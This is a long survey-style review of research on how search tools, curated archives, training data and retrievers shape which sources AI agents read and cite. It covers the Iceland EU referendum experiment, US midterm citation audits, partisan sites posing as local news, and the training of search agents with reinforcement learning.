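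Changing search providers can also change accuracy. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), one agent solved 57% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, with Brave, 58% with Exa and 64% with Tavily. The researchers attribute much of Tavily's advantage to a feature that writes an answer to each query from all the results. Selvam and Ghosh had switched this feature off. When it is on, a second language model interprets the sources before the agent reads anything, so any bias in that model becomes part of what the search tool returns.

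All these questions had one correct answer, so agents with different evidence could still reach the same conclusion. On the question about banning cars, which has no single correct answer, two agents that scored equally on facts could read different studies about shop sales and give different advice. An accuracy test would not detect this difference.

### A curated archive against the open web

A developer can restrict an agent to approved sources instead of changing its search engine. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. The University of Iceland runs a government-funded but editorially independent service that answers the public's questions about the EU. Its archive holds about 670 relevant articles by experts,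 all from 2011 to 2013.

The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate. A Gemini-based system answered each question once from the archive and once by searching the open web, with instructions to prefer reputable sources. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed most of the answers and flagged cited sources they considered unfit.

The web version addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations and the archive version in 48.5%. When the archive lacked the material, the system usually reported this. Answers that addressed the question were about equally accurate in both versions, but the reviewers judged 87% of those from the archive nearly ready to publish, compared with 72% of those from the web. This comparison somewhat favours the archive version, which may have answered the easier questions.

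Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the open-web answers and 6% of the archive answers. They called most of the flagged web sources untrustworthy, and common complaints were that a page was an opinion piece or came from a partisan outlet. Because editors had already approved the archive articles, reviewers could flag them only for being out of date, not for being one-sided. The 35% is informative by itself, but the difference between the two figures is not a fair measure of how much curation helped. Few of the flags had a second reviewer to confirm them.

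Web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as other web answers to address the question and read well in Icelandic, so a user could not have recognized the bad sources from the writing.

The web version also never cited one of the strongest sources, RÚV, which is Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in any of its 287 answers. The news outlets it cited had audiences to the right of the general population. But in a separate test with the same questions, model and search tool, and nearly the same prompt, RÚV received 50 citations and the political lean disappeared. The main differences were the date and the required format for listing sources. The researchers also recorded citations differently in the two tests, which might explain part of the contrast. Two audits of what looked like the same system would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about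 RÚV.

That separate test also measured whether instructions could replace curation. Listing trusted websites in the prompt raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. A public service that wants its agent to stay within approved sources will have to enforce the restriction in the search software.

### Fact-checks that include the answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) report the most impressive figures for curation in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to rate political claims on the six-step scale of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which measures how well a model finds the claims that deserve each label without giving that label to others, averaged over the labels, with 1 as a perfect score. Without retrieval, standard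 models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Giving models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the scores by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the correct summary was among the top three results 96% of the time, so the models mostly had to recognize the right summary and copy its verdict. The scores show that models can use a relevant source when they have one, but greatly overstate how much curation would help with a claim that nobody has checked. They also measure agreement with PolitiFact, so they reflect accuracy only to the extent that PolitiFact is right.

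Ordinary web search provided much of the same benefit when it worked. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and adding the curated summaries raised it by another 0.16. Even without the summaries, the search version of GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Gemini's search versions rarely cited anything and did worse than the same models without search.

DeVerna and colleagues also object that the sources the GPT models cited had a strong liberal bias. They scored each site by who shares it on Twitter, and zero on that scale doesn't mean neutral. Most of the sources had high reliability ratings. PolitiFact scores about −0.3, on the Democratic side, so replacing the open web with a PolitiFact archive would make the agent depend on a single publisher with the lean they describe.

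### What curation excludes and who decides

Curation replaces the coverage bias of a search engine's index with one that reflects the curator's choices. This is often an improvement for settled factual questions, because an editor can check every article and correct the bad ones. It works least well for disputed and changing subjects. In Iceland, the archive version failed most often on questions about people's positions in the debate, leaving 59% unanswered. Its articles were written before 2014, so they would have given little help to a voter trying to understand the arguments of 2026.

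Excluding sources also means excluding views. Some of the outlets that reviewers flagged most often opposed EU membership or had nationalist audiences. If those pages were inaccurate, leaving them out was right, but an agent that never reads them may describe their side of the argument badly. The reviewers' own views could also have influenced which outlets they distrusted. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers with expertise in the EU might seem to favour it, though they had asked the reviewers to judge sources by editorial standards, not political position.

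The list of trusted websites in the Icelandic experiment came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with the help of language models. The same project supplied the material for the questions and was the most cited website in the web answers. Reviewers flagged 10% of those citations. The project may well be good, but one person's classification influenced both the researchers' questions and the agent's choice of sources, and a voter reading the answers would have had no reason to suspect this.

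Einarsson and colleagues are wary of approved lists because these give editorial power to whoever maintains them. They discuss showing readers where each claim comes from, having an independent body label sources, and letting users choose which websites a query may draw on. User choice would avoid giving one institution a veto, but people could choose only sources that share their views. A public service could at least publish its list and the questions it couldn't answer from its archive.

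Neither step would reveal whether the archive is balanced. If every article in a city's archive is accurate but favours car bans, each will pass an individual check. The Icelandic reviewers judged answers on seven criteria that did not include balance, which Einarsson and colleagues recommend adding.

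## What deployed agents search for, read and cite

Researchers built or configured most of the agents in these experiments. Records of commercial products show which sources people's questions lead to in practice, but they are weaker evidence about causes because one company usually controls the model, the search tool and the instructions, and can change them all at once.

### Conversations from four platforms

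The most detailed of these records comes from Amani and colleagues, who recruited 613 people who obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. The histories contain 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT (84% of the total), Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also record when the agents searched, which results came back and which links appeared in the answers.

The agents searched in only 6.1% of turns on ChatGPT, 5.6% on Grok, 4.8% on DeepSeek and 2.6% on Claude. These averages include older conversations, and the rate has risen over time on all four platforms. Questions about travel, shopping and the weather often led to searches, while questions about programming and mathematics rarely did.

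Claude searched least in these conversations, but it searched most when the researchers sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 83% of the prompts, Grok 4.3 for 77%, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58% and GPT-5.3-chat for 14%. The prompts all came from ChatGPT users, and Claude's users may ask more questions about code, which rarely need a search.

The researchers also sent the prompts through the companies' APIs, which software developers use to connect to the models. A model may get different instructions there than in the consumer app. Five hundred of the prompts, half the total, had triggered a search when people originally typed them into ChatGPT. Through the API, GPT-5.3-chat answered at least 360 of those 500 without searching. Search rates measured through an API are therefore a poor guide to how often the app searches.

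Searching did not always make answers more accurate. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, collected answers again with search switched off, and had another model rate both sets for factual accuracy on a five-point scale. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50 but slightly lowered Claude's, from 3.41 to 3.29. Claude's drop is small for such a rough measure, since the rating model came within one point of human raters on only two-thirds of a sample of 30 answers.

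In the donated conversations, the platforms differed in how much they retrieved and how much of it they cited:

| Platform | Queries per prompt | Results per answer | Links cited per answer | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek cited similar numbers of links, so their citation rates differ mainly because they received different numbers of results. Grok cited very few of its results in the app but 25.5% of them through the API. The app's design may explain much of that gap, although the app conversations also came from older models.

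A few websites supplied much of what the agents read. Ten domains accounted for 21.3% of ChatGPT's results in the donated conversations and 32.3% of Grok's. Through the API, the figures were 47.8% for GPT-5.3-chat and 29% for Grok 4.3. The GPT-5.3-chat figure comes from fewer than 300 queries, so a few popular sites could easily dominate the results.

The platforms also drew on different websites. YouTube, like Reddit, was prominent on ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek but absent from Claude's results. DeepSeek's results often included Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site that did not appear in the other three platforms' results. On the car question, an agent with access to Reddit could read complaints from drivers and shopkeepers, while one without it would depend more on newspapers and official evaluations. The two agents might emphasise different things even if they reached the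 same verdict.

### Claims from pages that the agent did not cite

Amani and colleagues traced where the content of the answers came from by splitting them into single claims and having a model check each one against the retrieved pages. The model looked for support in the link right after the claim, then in the answer's other links, and then in pages the agent had retrieved but not cited. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited pages, depending on the platform and on whether the answers came from the app or the API. At least another 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page and probably came from what the agents' models had learned in training.

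An audit that scores only the links in an answer can therefore miss much of what shaped it. Suppose an answer about car bans makes 20 claims. Ten come from cited pages with an average lean of 0, six come from uncited pages with an average lean of +0.5 towards bans, and four come from the model's training. Across the 16 claims from web pages, the average lean is 6 × 0.5 / 16, or about 0.19, but an auditor who looked only at the links would report 0.

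The 14% to 53% range is only a rough estimate of the influence of uncited pages. An uncited page can support a claim that the model drew from its training data, which would make the estimate too high. But the check attributed any claim supported by a cited page to that page, even if the model had taken it from an uncited one, which would make the estimate too low. Only removing the uncited pages and running the model again would show whether the answer depended on them.

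On ChatGPT, claims supported only by uncited pages were nearly as accurate as claims supported by the nearest link. They scored 3.33 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47, while claims with no support in any retrieved page scored 2.84. The main problem with leaving pages uncited is that readers can't check these claims, and auditors can't see where they came from.

Agents also tended to cite domains that were more popular than the average domain they retrieved. Amani and colleagues describe the cited domains as more authoritative, but the ranking they used reflects popularity rather than authority. If agents read obscure sites but cite famous ones, their citations will make their reading look more mainstream than it was.

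### Five models on 35 Senate races

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) followed five models over the last 18 days before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Every day they asked each model the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races, collecting more than 15,750 answers. Because every model received the same wording, differences in what the models looked up could not be due to users asking different questions.

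The models searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions. Grok searched for almost every kind of information, including how to vote.

The models also cited different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news sites, and most of the rest were to Wikipedia and polls. GPT's most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press, Claude's was Yahoo, Gemini's was PBS and Grok's was the *New York Times*. Some models cited Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

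For most pairs of models, the overlap in sources was below 10%, even when both answered an identical question on the same day. If two answers each cite five sources and share one, the overlap is one of nine distinct sources, or 11%. At that length, an overlap below 10% would usually mean the answers share no sources.

Some of this variation could be random, since a model can cite different pages when asked the same question twice. But when Minici and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o-mini for news on ten topics, the median overlap between its lists of links was 80%. GPT-4o-mini is an older model and the task was simpler, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 80% and 10%.

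Because of these differences, a voter who asks Claude gets an answer built mainly from news reports and polls, while one who asks GPT gets more official information and more of the candidates' own claims. Neither approach is clearly better, because a campaign site is the best source for what a candidate promises but a poor one for whether the promise is realistic.

Different versions of a company's model can favour different sources. In May 2025, Minici and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured official and civil-society sources, such as the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Human Rights Watch. Eighteen months later, a newer Claude almost never cited government sites for the Senate races. The questions and the model had both changed, and the search tool may have too, so an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next.

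### Separating the model from the search engine

Two agents may end up with different sources because their models write different queries or pick different pages, or because their search engines return different results. The developer's instructions can influence every step.

The lack of campaign sites among Claude's sources probably stems from its queries. If it searches for "Senate race poll", even a perfectly balanced search engine will return few pages about a candidate's tax policy. Replacing the engine would change little, but telling Claude to look up the candidates' positions might help.

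Reddit and YouTube were absent from the roughly 27,000 results that Amani and colleagues recorded from Claude's searches, which suggests that the search engine is the cause instead. Claude writes its own queries, but it is very unlikely that none of them matched a Reddit page when Reddit ranked so highly on the other platforms. Either the engine doesn't index these pages, or a filter removes them before Claude can choose them.

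In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for product questions. They sorted the sources for 300 questions about consumer electronics into companies' own sites, independent media and social platforms. Social platforms made up 34% of Google's results, 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. We can't tell from the citations alone whether Claude ignored social platforms or never saw them, but Amani and colleagues' logs make the second more likely.

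However, agents that share a search engine don't necessarily use the same sources. For 1,000 requests to rank products and services, Chen and colleagues compared the domains each AI system cited with those in Google's top ten. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 12.6% for Claude, 15.2% for the AI search engine Perplexity, and only 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Gemini searched with Google. These percentages exaggerate the difference. If Google's top ten contained ten different domains and an agent cited four of them and no others, the overlap would be only 40%. Gemini's overlap was still far lower than that, so it must have sent different queries, chosen pages from further down the results, or received a different list from the one the public sees.

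The AI systems also cited newer pages than Google returned. For questions about cars, the median cited page was 148 to 217 days old, depending on the system, compared with 493 days for Google. Fang and colleagues found that models favour recent dates, which could explain part of this gap, but the search tools may also favour new pages. Chen and colleagues could find a date for only 44% of Google's pages about cars, so the true gap could be quite different.

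Models from the same company tend to cite the same outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* compared 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity on a scale where 1 means two models cite news outlets in identical proportions. Pairs from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. A shared search tool, shared instructions or similar training would each produce this pattern, and the data can't distinguish between them.

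Business agreements may also affect which outlets appear. Minici and colleagues compiled a list of 68 outlets with public partnerships with OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini ranked these outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them more of the places in its rankings. OpenAI may favour its partners, but it may also have signed agreements with the outlets it already found most useful, or partners may let its crawler in while other publishers block it. Southern reported later data on OpenAI's own index that showed no difference between publishers with and without a licence. Both findings could be right if the index includes all publishers equally but a later stage favours partners, or if OpenAI changed its search system between the two studies.

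### Why audits of cited sources disagree

Four audits of the sources behind AI answers reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* covered 366,087 citations from early 2025, collected on a site where people put questions to two AI search systems at once and choose the better answer. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI systems with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Minici and colleagues asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week and compared the results with Google News. Aral and colleagues compared Google's AI Overviews with the ordinary results for the same queries.

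| Audit | Baseline | Concentration | Credibility | Political leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* | None | High, especially for OpenAI | 90% to 96% of news citations from high-quality outlets | Mostly centre, some left, very little right |
| Zhang and colleagues | Google and Bing | Lower than the baseline | No better than the baseline | Left of zero, like the baseline |
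| Minici and colleagues | Google News | Fewer outlets than the baseline | Depends on the list of ratings | GPT and Claude further right than the baseline, Gemini slightly further left |
| Aral and colleagues | Ordinary Google results | Fewer little-visited sites than the baseline | Lower than the baseline | Further right and more centrist than the baseline |

The audits' findings on concentration differ partly because they counted different kinds of pages. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* covered only news, which made up 9% of all citations. OpenAI's models took 22.8% of their news citations from Reuters and 12.2% from the Associated Press. The top 20 outlets supplied 67.3% of news citations for OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of website, including shops and entertainment sites, where no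 source is as dominant as a news agency is in news.

How diverse an AI system's sources look also depends on the baseline. Google News, which is designed to show stories from many publishers, returned about 20 different outlets per topic over the week, compared with 11 for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for Claude. Gemini's average of 15 was not significantly lower than that of Google News. An AI system could offer fewer outlets than Google News and still draw on a wider range of sites than an ordinary page of Google results.

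The Gini index, the usual measure of concentration, can also mislead, because it can rise when a system's sources become more varied. It runs from 0, when every site gets the same number of citations, towards 1, when one site gets nearly all of them. If a system cites two newspapers ten times each, the index is 0. If it then also cites ten small sites once each, the index rises to 0.5. In real data, Perplexity had a higher index than Google's models (0.77 against 0.69), partly because it cited 1,430 news sites, many of them only once or twice, while Google's models cited 881.

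Zhang and colleagues also found that 37% of the domains in their data appeared only in the AI systems' citations. This is good evidence that AI search can reach sites that a person wouldn't see on the first page of Google or Bing for the same query. But each user may not get more variety, because the AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with about ten on a page of search results, and Grok cited none in 82% of its answers.

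Aral and colleagues found the opposite in a different product, AI Overviews, which referred to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary results did. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the AI systems cited less popular sites than Google or Bing returned. Even AI Mode, another Google product, cited less popular sites than Google's own results by both average and median rank. So there is probably no general answer to whether AI search favours famous websites.

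### How one rating can change a credibility result

The credibility results depend heavily on how raters score a few very common sources. Zhang and colleagues used scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, rescaled to run from −10 to 10. Wikipedia scored −0.9 and accounted for nearly a third of all appearances by rated sites. Gemini got the lowest credibility of any system, largely because 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia. Bing came first, largely because 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, which scores 6.3. These are poor grounds for ranking credibility, because Bing was linking to its own site and people rated Wikipedia highly in blind tests.

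Aral and colleagues' finding that AI Overviews use more low-credibility sources has a similar weakness. Their "low" group includes every site that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as medium-credibility. If Wikipedia is in that group, an AI Overview that cited Wikipedia instead of a newspaper would count as a shift to low-credibility sources. Separate figures for medium and low credibility would show whether people are seeing more low-credibility sources or only more medium-credibility ones.

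Minici and colleagues found that, by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, GPT-4o-mini's outlets were more factual than those in Google News, Claude's were slightly less factual, and Gemini's were about the same. When they checked this result against the list of reliable sources that Wikipedia's editors maintain, all three models did better than Google News. The finding for GPT-4o-mini is the firmest because it held on both lists.

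The high marks in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* are reassuring about the news outlets that AI systems cite, but they don't cover the 91% of citations that were not to news sites, or the pages the systems read without citing. Users may not be much of a check on sourcing either. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets significantly affected the choice. This supports Introna and Nissenbaum's doubt that the market would correct a biased search engine.

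### Left of zero but right of Google

The findings on political leaning are easier to reconcile. Suppose Google's sources average −0.3 on a scale where negative numbers are left-wing, and an agent's average −0.2. An audit that compares the agent with zero will find a left-wing bias, while one that compares it with Google will find a shift to the right. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* used zero as its baseline, while Minici and colleagues and Aral and colleagues used Google. Zhang and colleagues' data are consistent with this explanation, since all the systems they tested, including Google and Bing, averaged left of zero.

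The zero point of the political scale is a particular problem in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, which describes a pronounced liberal bias. The paper scored outlets by whether American Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. By that measure, 85.2% of the news citations from OpenAI's models were to centrist outlets, 14.5% to left-leaning ones and 0.3% to right-leaning ones. The left-leaning group included El País, Le Monde and the Russian business site RBC, which together supplied 3.9 of the 14.5 percentage points. Citing El País to answer a question about Spain would therefore add to an OpenAI model's measured liberal bias.

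Right-leaning outlets made up no more than 1.2% of news citations for any of the three companies, so an agent asked about a contested American issue may rarely cite a source that conservatives favour. The reason could be the outlets' quality rather than their politics, because sites that Republicans share more have lower quality ratings on average. To determine which, an audit would have to compare how often agents cite left- and right-leaning outlets with equal ratings.

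### Partisan websites that look like local news

Averages over thousands of outlets can hide a few sources that matter a lot for particular questions. In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of chatbots' answers about the midterms. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan website made to look like a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

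NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it benefits when chatbots appear to need them. That is a reason to repeat the audit independently, but not to dismiss the count, which others could check by opening the links. The figure applies to the questions NewsGuard asked and may not hold for all election questions. A Politico article about the audit, as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), said that voters are unknowingly getting partisan talking points in the form of neutral summaries. The citation count doesn't establish that, because an answer can cite a partisan site for a harmless fact such as the date of a debate.

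The US public broadcaster NPR found a similar problem when it asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. About half of the answers cited a network of sites that pose as local news and promote Democratic candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, so better filtering in ChatGPT's retrieval layer could probably have kept most of the pages out.

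When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the most detailed published plan. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The site may have influenced the ranking, but McCann may really have had the most detailed plan. Only a second run without the Beacon would show whether ChatGPT would have ranked him first anyway.

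Local races are an easy target because few other pages compete for a query that names one district and one issue. A site written for that query will look highly relevant, and an agent that tries lateral reading may find nothing about a site only a few months old. The agent could still notice that every story is about the same candidate, but only if it looked beyond the article it retrieved to the rest of the site.

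Broader audits of election answers are less useful for judging the effect of search. The company Forum AI had experts judge 12,542 answers from four chatbots, and its *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the midterms will be materially flawed. That figure combines factual errors, partisan slant and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Most of the flawed answers must therefore have failed only on slant or sources, where ratings depend more on the judges' opinions.

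Bad sources do not always lead to bad answers. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard compared AI answers with ordinary search results on false claims from foreign propaganda. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, but failed less often. The test was stricter for the chatbots, which failed if they repeated a false claim or left it unchallenged, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information. The chatbots' lower failure rate is therefore good evidence that a model can read a propaganda site without adopting its claims.

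## How search bias can outlast a single answer

Most of the effects described so far would disappear if the agent received different search results. A skew can last longer if it enters a model's weights during training, or if people publish pages that models wrote from skewed results and search engines then index those pages.

### What training text carries over

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and then from a smaller set of example conversations and preferred answers (post-training). Developers gather web text with crawlers, as search engines do, so coverage bias can enter the training text as well as the search index. The three failed car bans from the earlier example, which no crawler found, would be missing from both. Ranking bias doesn't enter the training text directly through crawling, because a crawl doesn't rank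 pages for a query.

Developers also decide how much weight to give each source. Suppose a training collection holds 1,000 biographies from the wider web, 30% of them about women, and 500 from Wikipedia, 20% of them about women. Overall, 26.7% of the biographies are about women. If the developer values Wikipedia's quality and includes it three times, that share falls to 24%, because the repetition gives more weight to Wikipedia's gaps as well as its accuracy.

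*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models' political stances match their training text. It covers three open models with separate pretraining collections, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two other language models sorted random samples of English documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political lean, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. The ratio was higher in the two post-training sets examined for OLMo 3, at 4.46 and 6.28 to 1. The sorting missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the true ratios may be higher.

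They then scored the documents on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the score is

(S − O) / (S + O)

The models' scores came from their answers to 239 statements from European voting questionnaires, with 2,160 answers per statement and varied wording. The average correlation between the models' scores and those of their training data was 0.88. The correlation was 0.96 for OLMo 3 after its first stage of post-training, and 0.66 for Pythia, which was not statistically significant.

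The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the four pretraining datasets also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model would match another developer's data almost as well as its own. Pythia differed from the other models on migration, although its training data leaned the same way as theirs. Ceron and colleagues say that their result doesn't establish causation, but they cite experiments in which deliberately aligning models with particular political opinions shifted their leaning slightly. So training can move a model's stances, but it is less clear how much of the usual lean comes from the balance of web text.

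We also can't tell from the study what search engines contributed. At most, it is evidence that the contents of the web and the developers' choices played a part. Those choices seem to have had a limited effect in pretraining, since the more and less heavily filtered collections leaned the same way on all eight issues and differed mainly in how strongly they leaned.

### Rewarding an agent for using one search engine

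Search engines are more directly involved when developers train a model to use them. *Search-R1* (2025) describes an early open system that did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to *PaperSearchQA* (2026), companies such as OpenAI probably did the same earlier with their own agents.

In each attempt, the model reasons, writes a query, reads the results and repeats this until it answers. The reward *r* is 1 if its answer exactly matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. As Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, set it out, training maximises

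E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

Here *x* is the question and *y* is the full record of the attempt, including the text the search engine returned. The second term penalises the model π for moving too far from a fixed reference version, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets the size of the penalty. The search engine supplies part of *y*, so it helps determine which behaviours earn a reward.

A common version of the method compares several attempts at one question and gives each an advantage:

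A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It accepts the top search result and answers correctly in two attempts, and looks further and answers wrongly in the other two. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely, including the decision to accept the top result. If all four attempts had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

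An agent could learn to trust a type of source in the same way. If the engine usually ranks large newspapers first, and they are usually right about the training questions, training will reward the agent for believing them. The agent might then keep trusting them when it uses another engine, or on a question such as the car ban, which has no correct answer to reward. This account is plausible but needs evidence from agents that switch engines.

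Jin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on accuracy. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with different search engines over the same copy of Wikipedia, and the engine affected how often the model learned to search. With an engine that returned random passages, the model soon stopped searching. With BM25, which matches words, it searched more and more often to make up for poor results. With E5, which matches meaning, it searched a moderate amount.

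They then tested the trained agents with other engines, including Google. These are the percentages of correct answers on a sample of factual questions from the test SimpleQA:

| Engine used in training | Tested with BM25 | Tested with E5 (approximate) | Tested with E5 (exact) | Tested with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 24.3 | 15.9 | 25.9 | 54.0 |
| E5 (approximate) | 27.0 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 60.3 |
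| E5 (exact) | 24.9 | 19.6 | 26.5 | 60.3 |

The search engine used in testing affected accuracy far more than the one used in training. Switching to Google for the test at least doubled every agent's accuracy, while the choice of training engine made a difference of at most 6 points, which could be due to chance with only about 190 questions. The agents also didn't consistently do better with the engine they had trained on. When tested with BM25, for instance, the agent trained on exact E5 beat the one trained on BM25 on all three sets of questions.

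Other work found that search skills carry over to new search environments. *SAGE* (2026) reports promising results for agents that trained on Wikipedia and then used Google. In *SearchGym* (2026), an agent trained in a simulated search environment beat one trained on the web by 4 points on one test of real web tasks and 17 on another.

These results suggest that agents' accuracy does not depend on the engine they trained with. But an agent could answer factual questions just as accurately with a new engine and still favour the outlets its old engine ranked first. Researchers could test for this by training two copies of a model with engines that rank different outlets first, then giving both copies the same conflicting pages and comparing which pages each copy relied on.

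### A gap that agents learned from

There is better evidence that coverage bias can have a lasting effect on an agent. Many researchers train search agents on the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that this copy lacked 295,331 documents needed for three standard sets of questions. As a result, 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions relied on evidence that no search of it could find.

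Researchers used four training methods to train agents on two versions of a document collection, one with documents missing and one with those documents added. Under identical test conditions, the agents trained on the incomplete version scored 2 to 6 points lower, a larger difference than those between the training methods.

The likely reason is that the agents had been rewarded for guessing. With the method from *Search-R1*, the model got at least one attempt right on 1,697 of the 3,321 questions that lacked evidence, presumably from memory or by luck. It was right in every attempt at 831 of them, so all the advantages were zero and it learned nothing from those questions. For the other 866, training favoured the attempts that happened to be right, even though searching had not supplied the evidence. When the researchers removed all the unanswerable questions and retrained, the difference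 between the two versions shrank to about 1 point or less and no longer favoured either one.

So a gap in the collection can make an agent worse at its task even after someone fills the gap. The agent loses skill, but its values don't change. If the gaps follow a pattern, as many of Wikipedia's do, they might also change its emphasis. For example, an agent that repeatedly found nothing about African cities in training could learn to answer questions about them from memory, but the experiment didn't compare subjects. Removing the unanswerable questions eliminated the difference between the two versions but did not make the agents more accurate. With the method from *Search-R1*, agents trained without those questions scored about 46%, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained on the full set. If most of the removed questions concerned neglected subjects, the agent would also get little practice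 searching for those subjects.

### Search models that favour machine-written text

Bias can also persist in the retrieval layer. In an early study, *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite every text in a collection of scientific abstracts and a collection of Wikipedia passages. They also had ChatGPT rewrite the abstracts. Human judges found the originals and the rewrites equally relevant to almost all of the queries they checked. But when the researchers mixed the two versions, all four neural retrievers ranked the machine-written text higher. Older word-matching methods mostly favoured the human text.

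Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result but showed that it depends on how developers train the retriever. All four neural retrievers in the original study had trained on MS MARCO, a large public set of queries and passages labelled for relevance. Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers before and after such training. The table shows how often one of them, Contriever, put the relevant Wikipedia passage first in its human or machine version:

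| Contriever's additional training | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human-written Wikipedia passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| The same passages rewritten by Llama 2 | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The right training data can reverse the preference for machine-written text, so the preference is not inherent in neural retrieval. The last row is the most worrying, because developers who train new retrievers on a web full of AI-written pages could unintentionally strengthen the preference.

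A larger comparison supports this. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every collection, while results for the other eight were mixed. Huang and colleagues suggest that passages labelled relevant share surface features with machine-written text, such as more predictable wording, and that retrievers learn to use these features as a shortcut.

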